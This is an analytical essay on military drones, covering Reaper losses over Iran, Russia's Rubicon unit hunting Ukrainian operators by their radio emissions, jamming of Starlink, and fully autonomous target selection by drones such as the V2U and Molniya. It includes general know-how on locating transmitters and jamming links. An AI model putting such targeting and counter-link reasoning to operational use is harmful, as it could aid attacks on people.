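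Deciding to strike takes much longer than the half-second delay. In the Mansour attack of 2003, the crew dropped its bombs about 12 minutes after receiving the order. Over Kandahar in 2001, an armed drone watched for almost an hour between the convoy's stop and a request for a direct line to the CIA. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces in Iran had "immediately addressed" more than 4,000 targets that appeared during the fighting. Caine gave no times and did not say which aircraft were involved, but US video, much of it apparently from Reaper cameras, shows strikes on missile launchers as they drove along roads. A half-second delay evidently does not stop a remotely piloted aircraft from finding moving vehicles and helping to destroy them.

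Faster reaction would help most when a leader is exposed only briefly, perhaps for the ten seconds it takes to cross a courtyard to a car. A crew that still needs a general's permission will miss the chance. A crew that already has permission loses half a second to the link and then has to wait for its missile to arrive, which usually takes longer. Giving the crew authority in advance would save minutes without removing anyone from the decision. Commanders would have to settle the questions that divided them over Kandahar beforehand, but an autonomous weapon would require that too.

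### Flying alone without choosing the target

Several tasks would go better if the aircraft didn't have to wait for its crew. It could fly home after losing its link, turn away or release flares when a missile appears, land itself, and keep its camera on a moving car. An air force could automate all of these parts of autonomous flight and still require a person to approve each attack.

If the link is down at the moment of attack and the leader has moved since launch, only autonomous engagement would allow a strike on the new position. That would require judgement of the kind people exercised in April 2026, after Iran shot down an F-15E. Reapers protected its weapons officer by attacking "military-aged males believed to be a threat" who came within three kilometres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Software can measure that distance and can probably detect a walking person, but people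 watching the video had to decide who was a threat, and even they may have been wrong about some of the men they killed. A machine that applied only the distance rule would have attacked any shepherd or rescuer who came that close.

A leadership strike requires an even narrower judgement, because the machine would have to recognise one person among others of similar age and build. The launchers that Reapers helped destroy in Iran are a poor guide to this task, because they are large and have a distinctive shape. US Central Command said its 2025 campaign in Yemen killed "numerous Houthi leaders", but it did not say which aircraft killed them or how they were identified.

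### The case for the Reaper

The Air Force's senior officers think the losses were worth it. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the chief of staff, told Congress in May 2026 that the Reaper was perhaps the "most valuable player" of the war and that no other aircraft came close to its number of strikes, though he would not give the number. During the heaviest fighting, Reapers flew about a dozen orbits over Iran at a time, each a continuous patrol that several aircraft kept up in turn. They looked for mobile launchers and parked aircraft, attacked some with their own missiles and marked others with a laser for fighters to bomb. Cantwell argues that one aircraft could do everything from finding a target to hitting it, and could call in other aircraft when it needed to save its weapons.

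A dozen orbits over the 40 days before the ceasefire come to 480 days of continuous patrol, during which the United States lost about 24 Reapers. That is roughly one aircraft for every 20 days of patrol, or a 5 percent chance of losing one per day of patrol. At $30 million an aircraft, the expected loss is about $1.5 million a day. The true loss rate could be higher, because a dozen orbits was probably the peak, or lower, because some of the 24 were lost on the ground. It would almost certainly be higher over a well-defended capital. Still, the estimate suggests that Reapers could wait over parts of Iran for days at a time if their owner was willing to keep replacing them.

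No air force would accept such losses with people on board. Each Reaper has a crew of two, so losing 45 two-seat crewed aircraft instead would have put 90 people at risk of death or capture. Commanders would have sent crewed aircraft on far fewer such patrols and so found fewer launchers. Cantwell's advice was to "Send in the MQ-9s every day, twice on Sunday." US forces also lost aircraft in the rescue after the F-15E shootdown. The Congressional Research Service lists two MC-130J special operations transports and four small helicopters that US forces destroyed themselves. The transports cost over $100 million each, so the pair cost as much as six or seven Reapers.

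This strongly supports taking the crew out of the aircraft but gives little reason to cut the data link. The people who flew the lost Reapers were safe in Nevada or South Dakota, and letting the aircraft choose its own targets would not have made them any safer.

Price is a more serious objection to the Reaper. In a notice quoted in Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026), the Pentagon called reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against layered defences with cheap anti-aircraft weapons. General Atomics closed the Reaper production line in 2025, and restarting it would take two to three years. The Air Force wants successors for about $10 million each (Trevithick, *USAF Wants MQ-9 Reaper Successor At A Fraction Of The Cost*, 2026). An earlier request to industry was for aircraft that could loiter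 for at least four hours 200 kilometres from base, and ideally for 20 hours at 1,500 kilometres.

Major General Christopher Niemi, who signed the requirements for the new aircraft, said that the Reaper's sensors drive its cost, which can reach $50 million with a full set. Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026) reported that the plan is to make the expensive sensors removable, so that the Air Force can take them off before sending the aircraft into the most dangerous airspace. Niemi also wants to follow the Air Force's uncrewed fighter programme, which made autonomous operation a design requirement from the start.

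That may work well for hunting launchers in large numbers. For a leadership strike, however, the Air Force would be removing its best cameras from the airspace where it most needed to recognise a particular person. Another aircraft or a source on the ground would then have to identify the leader, and if that happened after launch, the identification could reach the attacking aircraft only through a data link.

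## Russia's hunt for drone crews by their radio signals

The war in Ukraine offers much better evidence of an enemy exploiting data links than the Reaper losses do, although the main victims there are the drone crews. Since early 2025 a Russian organisation called Rubicon has specialised in finding Ukrainian drone operators, partly by their radio signals, and attacking them.

### The Rubicon centre

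Andrei Belousov, an economist who became Russia's defence minister in 2024, founded the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies on August 2 of that year. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), the aim was to have one body handle research, buying, training and combat with uncrewed systems. Volunteer projects had done much of this work before, and their ideas spread unevenly through the army. The institute, an American think tank, places Rubicon inside the Defence Ministry. In *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit*, Kulish (2026) reports two other Ukrainian accounts but could confirm neither. One official says Rubicon belongs to Russian military intelligence, and a battalion commander thinks the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, supports it.

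The best figures on Rubicon's size come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, which is outside both armies. It counts about 1,450 people at the end of March 2025 and about 5,000 in spring 2026, with permission to grow to 9,000. A standard combat detachment had 149 posts in early 2025 and now has 474. Only 29 of those are in the group that counters enemy drones, which has two radar teams, two electronic warfare teams and two teams that search for radio transmissions. The detachment's attack groups have 178 people flying first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video from an onboard camera. The few people searching for transmissions can direct many of these attack crews.

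Rubicon usually attacks targets far behind the Ukrainian front line. In summer 2025 one Russian army assigned Rubicon the targets more than 10 kilometres from the front and left closer ones to its other drone units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). A second Russian army, whose zone extended 25 kilometres behind the front, listed antennas, signal repeaters and satellite terminals among its priority targets.

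### How a transmission reveals its source

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so its power falls with the square of the distance. A receiver 100 times as sensitive can therefore detect the same transmitter from ten times as far away.

Detecting a signal is also easier than decoding it. The drone must receive a signal clear enough to decode each command, while the enemy only has to detect a transmission. Encryption doesn't prevent detection, because it hides the content of a message but not the radio signal.

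At the frequencies most drones use, the curve of the Earth also limits detection. For two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂). If the receiving antenna is 10 metres up, the horizon is about 54 kilometres away for a drone at 100 metres and about 425 kilometres away for an aircraft at 10,000 metres. Flying higher improves an aircraft's connection with its own side but also exposes it to more enemy receivers.

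A crew on the ground is harder to detect. If its antenna is 2 metres up, the same formula gives a range of about 19 kilometres over flat, open country, and hills or buildings reduce that. prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, relaying a Financial Times report, says Rubicon can detect operators up to 10 kilometres from the front. That is plausible if the receivers are a few kilometres behind the Russian line.

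Direction finding estimates where a detected signal comes from by combining bearings from two or more receivers or by comparing when the signal reaches each one. At a distance of 10 kilometres, an error of one degree in a bearing shifts the estimated position by about 175 metres. The phone positions behind the failed Baghdad strikes of 2003 had a similar error, but unlike a satellite-guided bomb, a drone with a camera can search an area of that size before it attacks.

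A link can also reveal its users without anyone intercepting a signal. After Russian forces lost access to the Starlink satellite internet service in early 2026, they turned to Wi-Fi antennas that need a clear view of each other. A Ukrainian sergeant said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Starlink replacement is giving away its positions* that the Russians therefore have to put the antennas in the open, and that when his unit spots one, a drone crew or a jamming station is probably nearby.

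### What the hunt has done to Ukrainian crews

One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week in one location, according to RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*. The article attributes the figure to Rob Lee, a former US Marine officer at the Foreign Policy Research Institute who often visits Ukrainian units. A Ukrainian battalion commander told Lister and Gak, in *Russia's drone revolution heaps pressure on Ukrainian defenses*, that his unit had lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week. Both accounts describe very bad weeks in particular places, so they are a poor guide to average losses.

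Russian figures cover a longer period but have other problems. The Kyiv Independent reports in *Deadly, elite, and scaling* that Rubicon published videos of 31 strikes in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November, but it could not verify them. The monthly number rose 70-fold while Rubicon's staff probably grew no more than a few times over, so some of the increase may reflect a decision to publish more footage.

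According to LostArmour, a pro-Kremlin website that catalogues strikes, more than 25 percent of Rubicon's strikes as of September 2025 had hit drones, and another 15 percent had hit radar, communications and electronic warfare equipment. A New York Times analysis cited by the Kyiv Independent found 97 percent of the site's entries accurate. The sample may still be unrepresentative, because Russia chooses which videos to release.

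Outside analysts credit Rubicon with important local successes. It played a key part in driving Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region in early 2025, though largely by cutting the supply road with drones on fibre-optic cables. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute finds that elite drone units brought Russia no breakthrough that autumn. Much of the Western reporting on Rubicon relies on Lee's institute and his interviews, so agreement between articles is weaker confirmation than it looks.

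None of these sources separates the crews Rubicon found by their signals from those it found with cameras or by following supply vehicles. The hunt for operators has clearly done real damage, but how much of that damage came from tracking radio emissions is unknown. An autonomous drone would not have saved a crew that a Russian camera spotted unloading a truck.

Rubicon has its own crews and antennas, and Ukraine hunts them in the same way. In October 2026, a Ukrainian general claimed that his corps had used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found, and that Rubicon's morale had fallen sharply (Zoria, 2026, *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. In Vivaldi, it became the target*). Rubicon has also lowered its entry standards to grow. It was still active in December, when a Ukrainian air defence officer told Kulish that its arrival near Kharkiv had caused a surge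 of drone attacks on the city.

### Jamming, finding the aircraft and finding the crew

An enemy can jam a data link or use its signals to locate the aircraft or the operator. Discussions of emissions often treat these as one risk, although the importance of each varies by aircraft.

All three threats are serious for a small drone at the front. Jamming is easier when the jammer is closer to the drone than the operator is. If the jammer is 2 kilometres from the drone and the operator is 20 kilometres away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times as strong as the operator's for the same transmitted power. Locating the operator does the most lasting damage, because a trained pilot can fly hundreds of drones. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said that drones, unlike pilots, are easy to replace.

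The crew of an aircraft controlled by satellite from another continent is in little danger of being located by its radio signals. A Reaper crew in Nevada is far beyond the horizon of any receiver in Iran. The launch team near the runway transmits within the region, but an air base is large and the enemy generally already knows where it is.

Locating the aircraft by its transmissions matters somewhat more. A Reaper at high altitude is above the horizon for receivers hundreds of kilometres away, although its satellite antenna points upward and sends only a little of its signal towards the ground. But that altitude also exposes it to radar, which can detect a Reaper easily. Radio silence would help a stealthy aircraft more, because its transmissions might be the easiest way to find it. It would also help against a defender who keeps radars off to avoid attack and relies on receivers.

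Jamming matters most to an aircraft flown from another continent, because its crew may lose control of it without anyone firing a shot. Some of the Reapers lost in the Iran war crashed after their links failed, but no one has said whether jamming was the cause.

Most of Ukraine's "mid-strike" drones, which attack dozens of kilometres behind the front, fly using Starlink, which had a reputation for being largely immune to jamming. Defense One (2023) was already discussing Russian satellite jamming around Bakhmut in 2023. By July 2026 Russia had a system that could disrupt Starlink over about 20 square kilometres, according to *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (Hunder, 2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, said that Ukraine had detected about ten such systems.

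A jammer that covers 20 square kilometres, a circle about 5 kilometres across, cannot protect a whole region, but it could protect a headquarters or a leader's residence, where a defender would want it most. The finding weakens the assumption that an enemy cannot jam a satellite link, though it does not apply directly to the Reaper, which uses different satellites.

Jammers are also detectable because they have to transmit at high power. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026) describes the Russian system as six trailers of dish antennas pointed at the satellites overhead, with a strong electronic signature. Ukraine had destroyed two by July, one of them within hours of detecting it. A crew commander said that Starlink drones then flew in the area without problems. Russia has apparently kept building the jammers. Vivdych's *Ukraine says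 it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast* (2026) says that Ukraine reported hitting another in November, a week after an adviser warned that more were on the way.

A satellite link can also fail because its owner switches it off. SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, blocked unauthorised Russian terminals in early 2026 at Ukraine's request. It also prevents terminals from working over Russian territory, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) explains, so Ukraine could not rely on Starlink to guide a drone to a target in Moscow. This is a good reason for any country without its own satellites to use autonomous, or at least pre-programmed, weapons, but a much weaker one for the United States.

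### Protecting a link without giving it up

An aircraft with no data link has no signal to jam and no operator transmitting to it, so autonomy deals with all three harms. But militaries have other remedies, most of which keep a person in contact with the aircraft.

The most complete protection is a fibre-optic cable, a thin glass fibre that the drone unwinds behind it and that carries video and commands as light. Jamming has no effect on the link, which produces no radio signal for a direction finder to locate. Russia was the first to use such cables on first-person-view attack drones, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), though wire-guided weapons are much older.

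A fibre-optic cable could guide a strike on a commander near the front line, but it could not reach a capital hundreds of kilometres away. The Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales* puts its reach at up to 50 kilometres, and sometimes more. A drone trailing a cable is also badly suited to circling for hours. The cable's weight reduces the drone's range and the warhead it can carry, as Beskrestnov pointed out in an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A 50-kilometre spool that used to cost about $300 now costs about $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled attack drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. Even in summer 2025, fibre-optic drones made up only 111 of the 560 that one Russian army allotted each day to the zone between 5 and 10 kilometres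 behind the Ukrainian front.

For longer distances, an aircraft can aim a narrow beam at a satellite. A receiver off to one side then picks up much less of the signal. The aircraft's antenna also picks up less interference from the side, which makes it harder to jam from the ground. Disrupting a satellite link can take a lot of equipment, such as the Russian jammer's six trailers of dishes.

An aircraft can also stay silent for most of the flight and transmit only briefly. This gives the enemy less time to detect and locate it, but the operator sees a few pictures instead of continuous video. That might be enough for a leadership strike, which needs one decision about one person. The aircraft could find a possible target by itself, send a picture and wait for an answer. If the enemy jams the area around the leader, the operator would have to approve the strike before the aircraft enters that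 area, and the person in the picture might move or be joined by others before the weapon hits. The longer that gap, the more the operator's approval resembles a planner's entry of an address before launch.

If a crew works some distance from its antenna, an enemy that finds the transmitter destroys equipment instead of killing pilots. But losing enough antennas and satellite terminals can still leave a unit unable to fly. The Kyiv Independent describes Russian attacks on this equipment as a form of encirclement, even though the terminals are probably cheaper than the drones that destroy them. Ukrainian crews also disguise their positions and change launch sites.

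Changing frequencies also helps, but only temporarily. The officer who spoke to Kulish said that Ukrainian jammers still could not reliably stop Russian drones using new frequencies, and that work on a solution was under way. *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024) estimates that drones need updates to their radios, software and "behavioural logic" every six to twelve weeks to stay effective. This suggests that drones without a radio link would still face new countermeasures, because an enemy who could no longer jam the radio would look for ways to deceive the camera or the software behind it.

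Ukraine's mid-strike campaign is probably the best evidence that a vulnerable link can still be worth having. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in May 2026 that strikes more than 20 kilometres away had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. Human operators flew most of these missions over Starlink. Lee called the campaign perhaps the most important battlefield development of the year, but warned that it would become harder if Russia built many more jammers. Some Ukrainian drones can already attack without the link, but the campaign did not need all of them to.

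Russia, too, evidently thought that being able to control drones in flight was worth the extra emissions and the risk of jamming. The Shahed can fly to a fixed target without a link, yet Russia fitted some of them with Starlink terminals so that pilots could stay in contact deep inside Ukraine. More recently, it has also connected groups of Shaheds to one another by radio.

### Silent aircraft can still be found

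Cutting the link removes one source of emissions, but an aircraft still reflects radar and gives off heat and noise. Rubicon has radar teams as well as radio-reconnaissance teams, and in 2026 the Defence Ministry assigned it to help stop Ukraine's mid-range drones. *WATCH Elite Russian drone unit hunt Ukrainian UAVs*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, describes video of more than a dozen interceptions. Some used only a thread dropped from above to tangle the drone's propeller, which works whether or not the drone has a data link.

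Ukraine's defence against long-range drones shows that defenders can stop most drones in a very large attack even if many of them receive no commands. Russia launched 1,567 attack drones on May 13 and 14, 2026, and Ukraine's air force reported shooting down or suppressing 1,473 of them, or 94 percent. Many were probably Shahed types flying to targets chosen before launch. The figures don't show how much flying without a radio link helps a drone survive, because the air force did not give separate rates for drones with and without links, and "suppressing" can include jamming satellite navigation, which a drone may still need after it has lost its operator. A fast or stealthy aircraft would be harder to stop than a Shahed, but that advantage would come from its speed and shape.

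An aircraft can also give itself away by searching with radar. An enemy can detect the radar's signal, often from farther away than the radar can detect a target. The signal reaches the enemy's receiver after a one-way trip, but the radar relies on an echo, which requires a trip to the target and back, so the echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance.

A camera avoids this problem because it gives off no signal. But recognising a person takes a much clearer picture than recognising a truck, and clouds, roofs and trees can block the view. An autonomous aircraft looking for a leader might have to fly lower or closer than one looking for vehicles, which would make it easier to see and hear.

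## Drones that attack without a link in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have good reason to build drones that need less help from a pilot, because of jamming and because Russia hunts drone crews by their radio signals. Engineers have automated the pilot's work piece by piece. Software now follows stored routes, navigates without satellites and steers the last stretch of many attacks. In a few drones it also seems to choose the target.

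### From stored routes to lock-on

A drone can fly most of its route without a link if people plan the route beforehand. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and drone makers, gives the example of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. An operator usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target and sets out the mission minute by minute. Because refineries don't move, the plan is still valid when the drone arrives. Even so, the Lyutyi flies only parts of the route by itself, and operators mostly steer the final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how they stay in contact with the drone.

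A drone that follows a stored route by satellite navigation can get lost when the enemy jams the signal. Some long-range drones therefore compare the view from their camera with stored images of the ground. These drones navigate autonomously, but people still choose the target. In a 2024 demonstration, Ukrainian forces flew the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone with software for navigating under jamming, 95 kilometres into contested territory. It could find its way without satellites but still needed a link to report what it found. It located an air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates, and a Ukrainian rocket launcher then hit the battery.

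Software can also take over at the end of the flight. With a lock-on system, the pilot flies by video until the target is in view, confirms it and flips a switch. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates machine vision on Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition to mid-to-late 2023 and Ukraine's demonstrations of similar drones to March 2024. Lock-on helps because many Russian jammers protect only the few hundred metres around valuable equipment. If the pilot has confirmed the target from outside that area, losing the signal no longer matters much.

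Lock-on also removes a delay that is much longer for these pilots than for a Reaper crew. According to CSIS, pilots of small drones face a lag of two to three seconds, in which a car at 60 kilometres per hour moves 33 to 50 metres. CSIS says this lag alone may make automatic steering necessary against a fast vehicle. This supports the argument about speed better than anything in the Reaper's record, but the drone only has to follow a target that a person has already picked.

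### What the success figures measure

The most widely quoted figures on these systems come from the same CSIS study, which estimates that around 10 to 20 percent of ordinary drone attacks succeed, compared with around 70 to 80 percent of those using autonomous navigation. CSIS describes the latter as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate near 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. With autonomous navigation, Ukrainian units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

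The improvement is smaller for good pilots. Highly skilled operators already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. Much of the benefit seems to come from making a novice about as useful as an expert, or more so. That helps an army that keeps losing pilots, but an air force planning a leadership strike would presumably use its best crew anyway.

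The CSIS figures have other limits. The study covers the period up to 2024, and both armies have changed their jammers and drones since. Some interviewees make the equipment and have an interest in its reputation. CSIS does not present the figures as the result of a trial comparing similar crews and targets with and without the software. A strike also counts as a success if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so a drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weakest point.

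For leadership strikes, the main limitation is that lock-on begins only once the drone is within sight of the target and the operator has confirmed it. The figures measure how often the drone then reaches the target. They do not measure how often software would have picked the right target by itself, and CSIS found that people still made the engagement decisions in Ukraine.

The study also reports that the distance at which onboard software recognises a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. The extra 25 seconds gives a pilot longer to check the target before the jamming starts. But the software only sorts objects into types. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that works at about a kilometre, recognises infantry, civilian cars,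 minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, none of which singles out a particular person.

### Harpy and Harop

An older pair of Israeli weapons shows that leaving the attack decision to the machine is a choice that depends on the target. IAI, which makes both, advertises the Harpy as "Fully Autonomous". Its crew can launch it without knowing where the target is, and it then searches for an enemy radar and dives on it.

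The later Harop looks for targets with a camera. IAI's *HAROP* brochure (2025) says that it can fly for nine hours, search an area, find and identify targets, and plan its own attack route. The brochure lists tanks, supply depots and command posts among its targets. Yet IAI keeps a person in control of the attack who can call it off, which the company says is to avoid collateral damage.

The difference makes sense because an air-defence radar transmits a distinctive signal that few civilian objects produce, while a command post may be an ordinary building with civilians next door. The Harpy can't detect who is standing beside the radar either, but it is unlikely to identify a school as a radar. A leadership strike is much closer to the work of the Harop, for which IAI kept the operator.

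Keeping the operator has a price, because the immunity to jamming that the brochure advertises covers satellite navigation and not the operator's link.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the best-known candidate for a drone that selects its own targets, as the Harpy does, but with a camera. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed the drone at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024 and published a description of it on June 9, 2025. The agency said that the V2U searches for and selects targets by itself, and that Russian forces were using it near Sumy in northeastern Ukraine. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that the drone has only one satellite-navigation module, which the agency took as a sign that Russia expects jamming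 and relies on the camera instead.

In April 2026, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judged that Russia's V2U drone was likely a fully autonomous system in combat use. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power to recognise objects. Observers had also seen V2Us fly under heavy jamming, pick targets independently and move in groups, apparently using visual markings on the aircraft to stay together.

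The missing parts are the strongest evidence on that list. Footage of an attack is easy to misread. Ukrainian specialists consulted by CSIS thought the flight path in one Lancet strike, which the manufacturer had presented as an example of its advanced guidance, looked like the work of a human pilot. In a 2025 collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko thought Russian claims of drones that choose their own targets probably described software that steers the drone after a person has approved the target. That reading was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't explain a drone that has no means of receiving the approval.

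Some doubt remains about whether the V2U always attacks without a link. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a pilot can also fly it by video, which would require a link. Russia may build the V2U in more than one version, in which case wreckage from one attack wouldn't show how another drone selected its target.

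Russia has also continued to combine autonomy with data links. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 19, 2025. That drone also had a radio control system.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the southeastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once it was close, its onboard software chose exactly what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

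The drone was a Molniya, not a V2U. The Molniya is a cheap foam and plywood aircraft that Russian volunteers first built in garages. The minicomputer inside, an Nvidia product for students and developers, costs a few hundred dollars. If the Ukrainian account is right, onboard target selection no longer requires a specialised or expensive weapon.

Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, summarised the Times report and wrote that experts believed Russia had never before killed people without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher cited in Kramer's article, said more narrowly that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. The V2U had by then been used against Ukrainian forces for over a year, so it may well have killed soldiers earlier without anyone establishing how it selected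 them.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out evidence that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found the Nvidia minicomputers inside, and because Russia had not encrypted the data, they could read the code and see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They said the code showed which types of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

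With no antenna and no transmissions, the drone almost certainly had no pilot on a radio link, but it could have been flying to stored coordinates, using its camera and minicomputer only for navigation. The main evidence that the machine selected its target is therefore the code, and the public has only the Ukrainian investigators' account of what it contained. Reporters photographed the modules inside two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. On balance, the Ukrainian account is convincing, particularly since investigators had found similar wreckage before July 6 and said Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

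Machine selection of targets may not have caused these deaths. The drone crashed on its way to the target, which looks like a failure of autonomous flight, though human pilots crash too. People in the Russian military had already decided to attack a gas station in a city. Local air-defence officials said Russia was trying out the drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A pilot watching by video might have steered round the wall, or seen Bubynets running and turned away, but a pilot with the same orders might equally have hit the tanks.

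### How much the machine decided

*Defining Autonomy*, the July 2026 CSIS paper that Bondar also co-wrote, says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself. The paper sets a much higher standard than the US definition does. Given only a goal, the drone would have to plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. In Zaporizhzhia, people picked the gas station and programmed the drone to fly there. The Molniya would therefore fail the CSIS test, but it could still count as an autonomous weapon under the US definition because software made the final selection.

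The drone also decides more when it may search a larger area. Choosing a fuel tank within one gas station is a small decision. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes the V2U looking for tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences as far as 60 kilometres behind the front. If that is right, the software chooses which crew to kill, and where.

Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a company called Aero Center, told New Scientist about a 2024 trial with even fewer restrictions. He said his drones flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever they found in a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the trial near the town of Chasiv Yar, with ten drones. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to AVBrief's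 *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the trial, and his company has not repeated it. If it happened, Ukraine was probably the first side in the war to kill people with fully autonomous drones.

The drones sent back no video, so the company learned the result only when pilots flew other drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). This problem would be far worse after a strike on a leader, because the attacker would need to know whether the leader was dead before deciding what to do next and could not learn that from a drone that destroys itself without sending anything back.

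### Recognising a vehicle and knowing a person

All of these systems look for a type of object. A V2U can target any howitzer, for example, and Calibre Defence considers recognising howitzers and armoured vehicles very achievable because so little else looks like them. It is more doubtful about the civilian cars and vans that soldiers on both sides use near the front, which software would struggle to tell from other traffic unless it detected people in uniform getting in. A leader's car is hard to pick out in a city for the same reason, and recognising the car does not show who is inside.

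Adding more types to the list wouldn't solve this. Much of what makes a tank a legitimate target is visible, but a leader is a target because of his identity and position, which a camera may not be able to establish even with a clear view. A camera also can't see who is inside a building, such as the one in Kandahar where American commanders believed Mullah Omar was in 2001. Knowing who is present depends mostly on intelligence from other sources.

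A drone searching for one person can produce more false matches than correct ones. If, for illustration, its software wrongly matched one stranger in a thousand to the leader, and the drone saw 3,000 people while searching a district, it would produce about three false matches and at most one correct match. If the leader had left the district, every match would be false. A stricter standard for a match would reduce the false ones but make the software more likely to miss the leader.

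Intelligence that narrows the search to a courtyard with ten people reduces the chance of a false match to about one in a hundred, without any improvement in the drone. The chance is higher if the people around the leader resemble him, as relatives often do.

Jules Hurst, in the Modern War Institute collection, warns that recognition software works reliably only in conditions that match its training. He cites a Google system that recognised vehicles on the road but made startling errors when they were overturned. The best current models cope much better with unfamiliar scenes, but Ukrainian companies use small models that run on cheap chips. CSIS says engineers must keep retraining these models as the enemy changes its camouflage. An army sees thousands of enemy vehicles and can learn from each failed attack on them, but it may get only one chance to attack a leader.

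Hurst would let such software run unsupervised only where the likely harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, where the harm is reversible, or where an operator can limit the risk. An attack on a person by a drone with no link meets neither of the last two conditions, and in a city it would often not meet the first.

Decoys make these problems worse, and both armies in Ukraine use them. Their inflatable tanks and fake artillery deceive people as well as software. CSIS reports that onboard recognition can help expose decoys, but also lists them among the main unsolved problems. Hitting an inflatable tank wastes a cheap drone, but attacking a leader's decoy convoy may kill the people in it and warn the leader, as the failed missile strike of 1998 warned bin Laden.

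People make these mistakes too, even with good video and plenty of time. In an introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), the journalist Nick Turse cites secret Pentagon documents showing that 90 percent of those killed in one US drone campaign in Afghanistan were not the primary targets. That figure includes anyone who died alongside the intended person, so it does not mean that operators misidentified nine people in ten. Still, it suggests that human control is a much weaker safeguard than its defenders sometimes suppose.

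Kramer reports that some experts argue armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. A shell or an unguided bomb hits whatever is there, while a drone could check the target first and call off the attack. This is a good argument when the software can recognise what the drone should avoid. Software that recognises vehicles could prevent an attack on an empty parking space, and software that recognises people might prevent an attack on a crowd. But if the leader's driver is standing alone in the courtyard, software that recognises him only as a person would not prevent the attack.

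Circumstances can also change in ways that are not visible at the scene. The leader's family may have arrived and gone inside. He may have agreed to surrender, or his government may have accepted a ceasefire while the drone was in the air. An operator who learns of such a change can abort a Harop's attack over its data link. A drone without a link will act on what its planners believed at launch, which is more likely to be out of date the longer the drone waits over the target.

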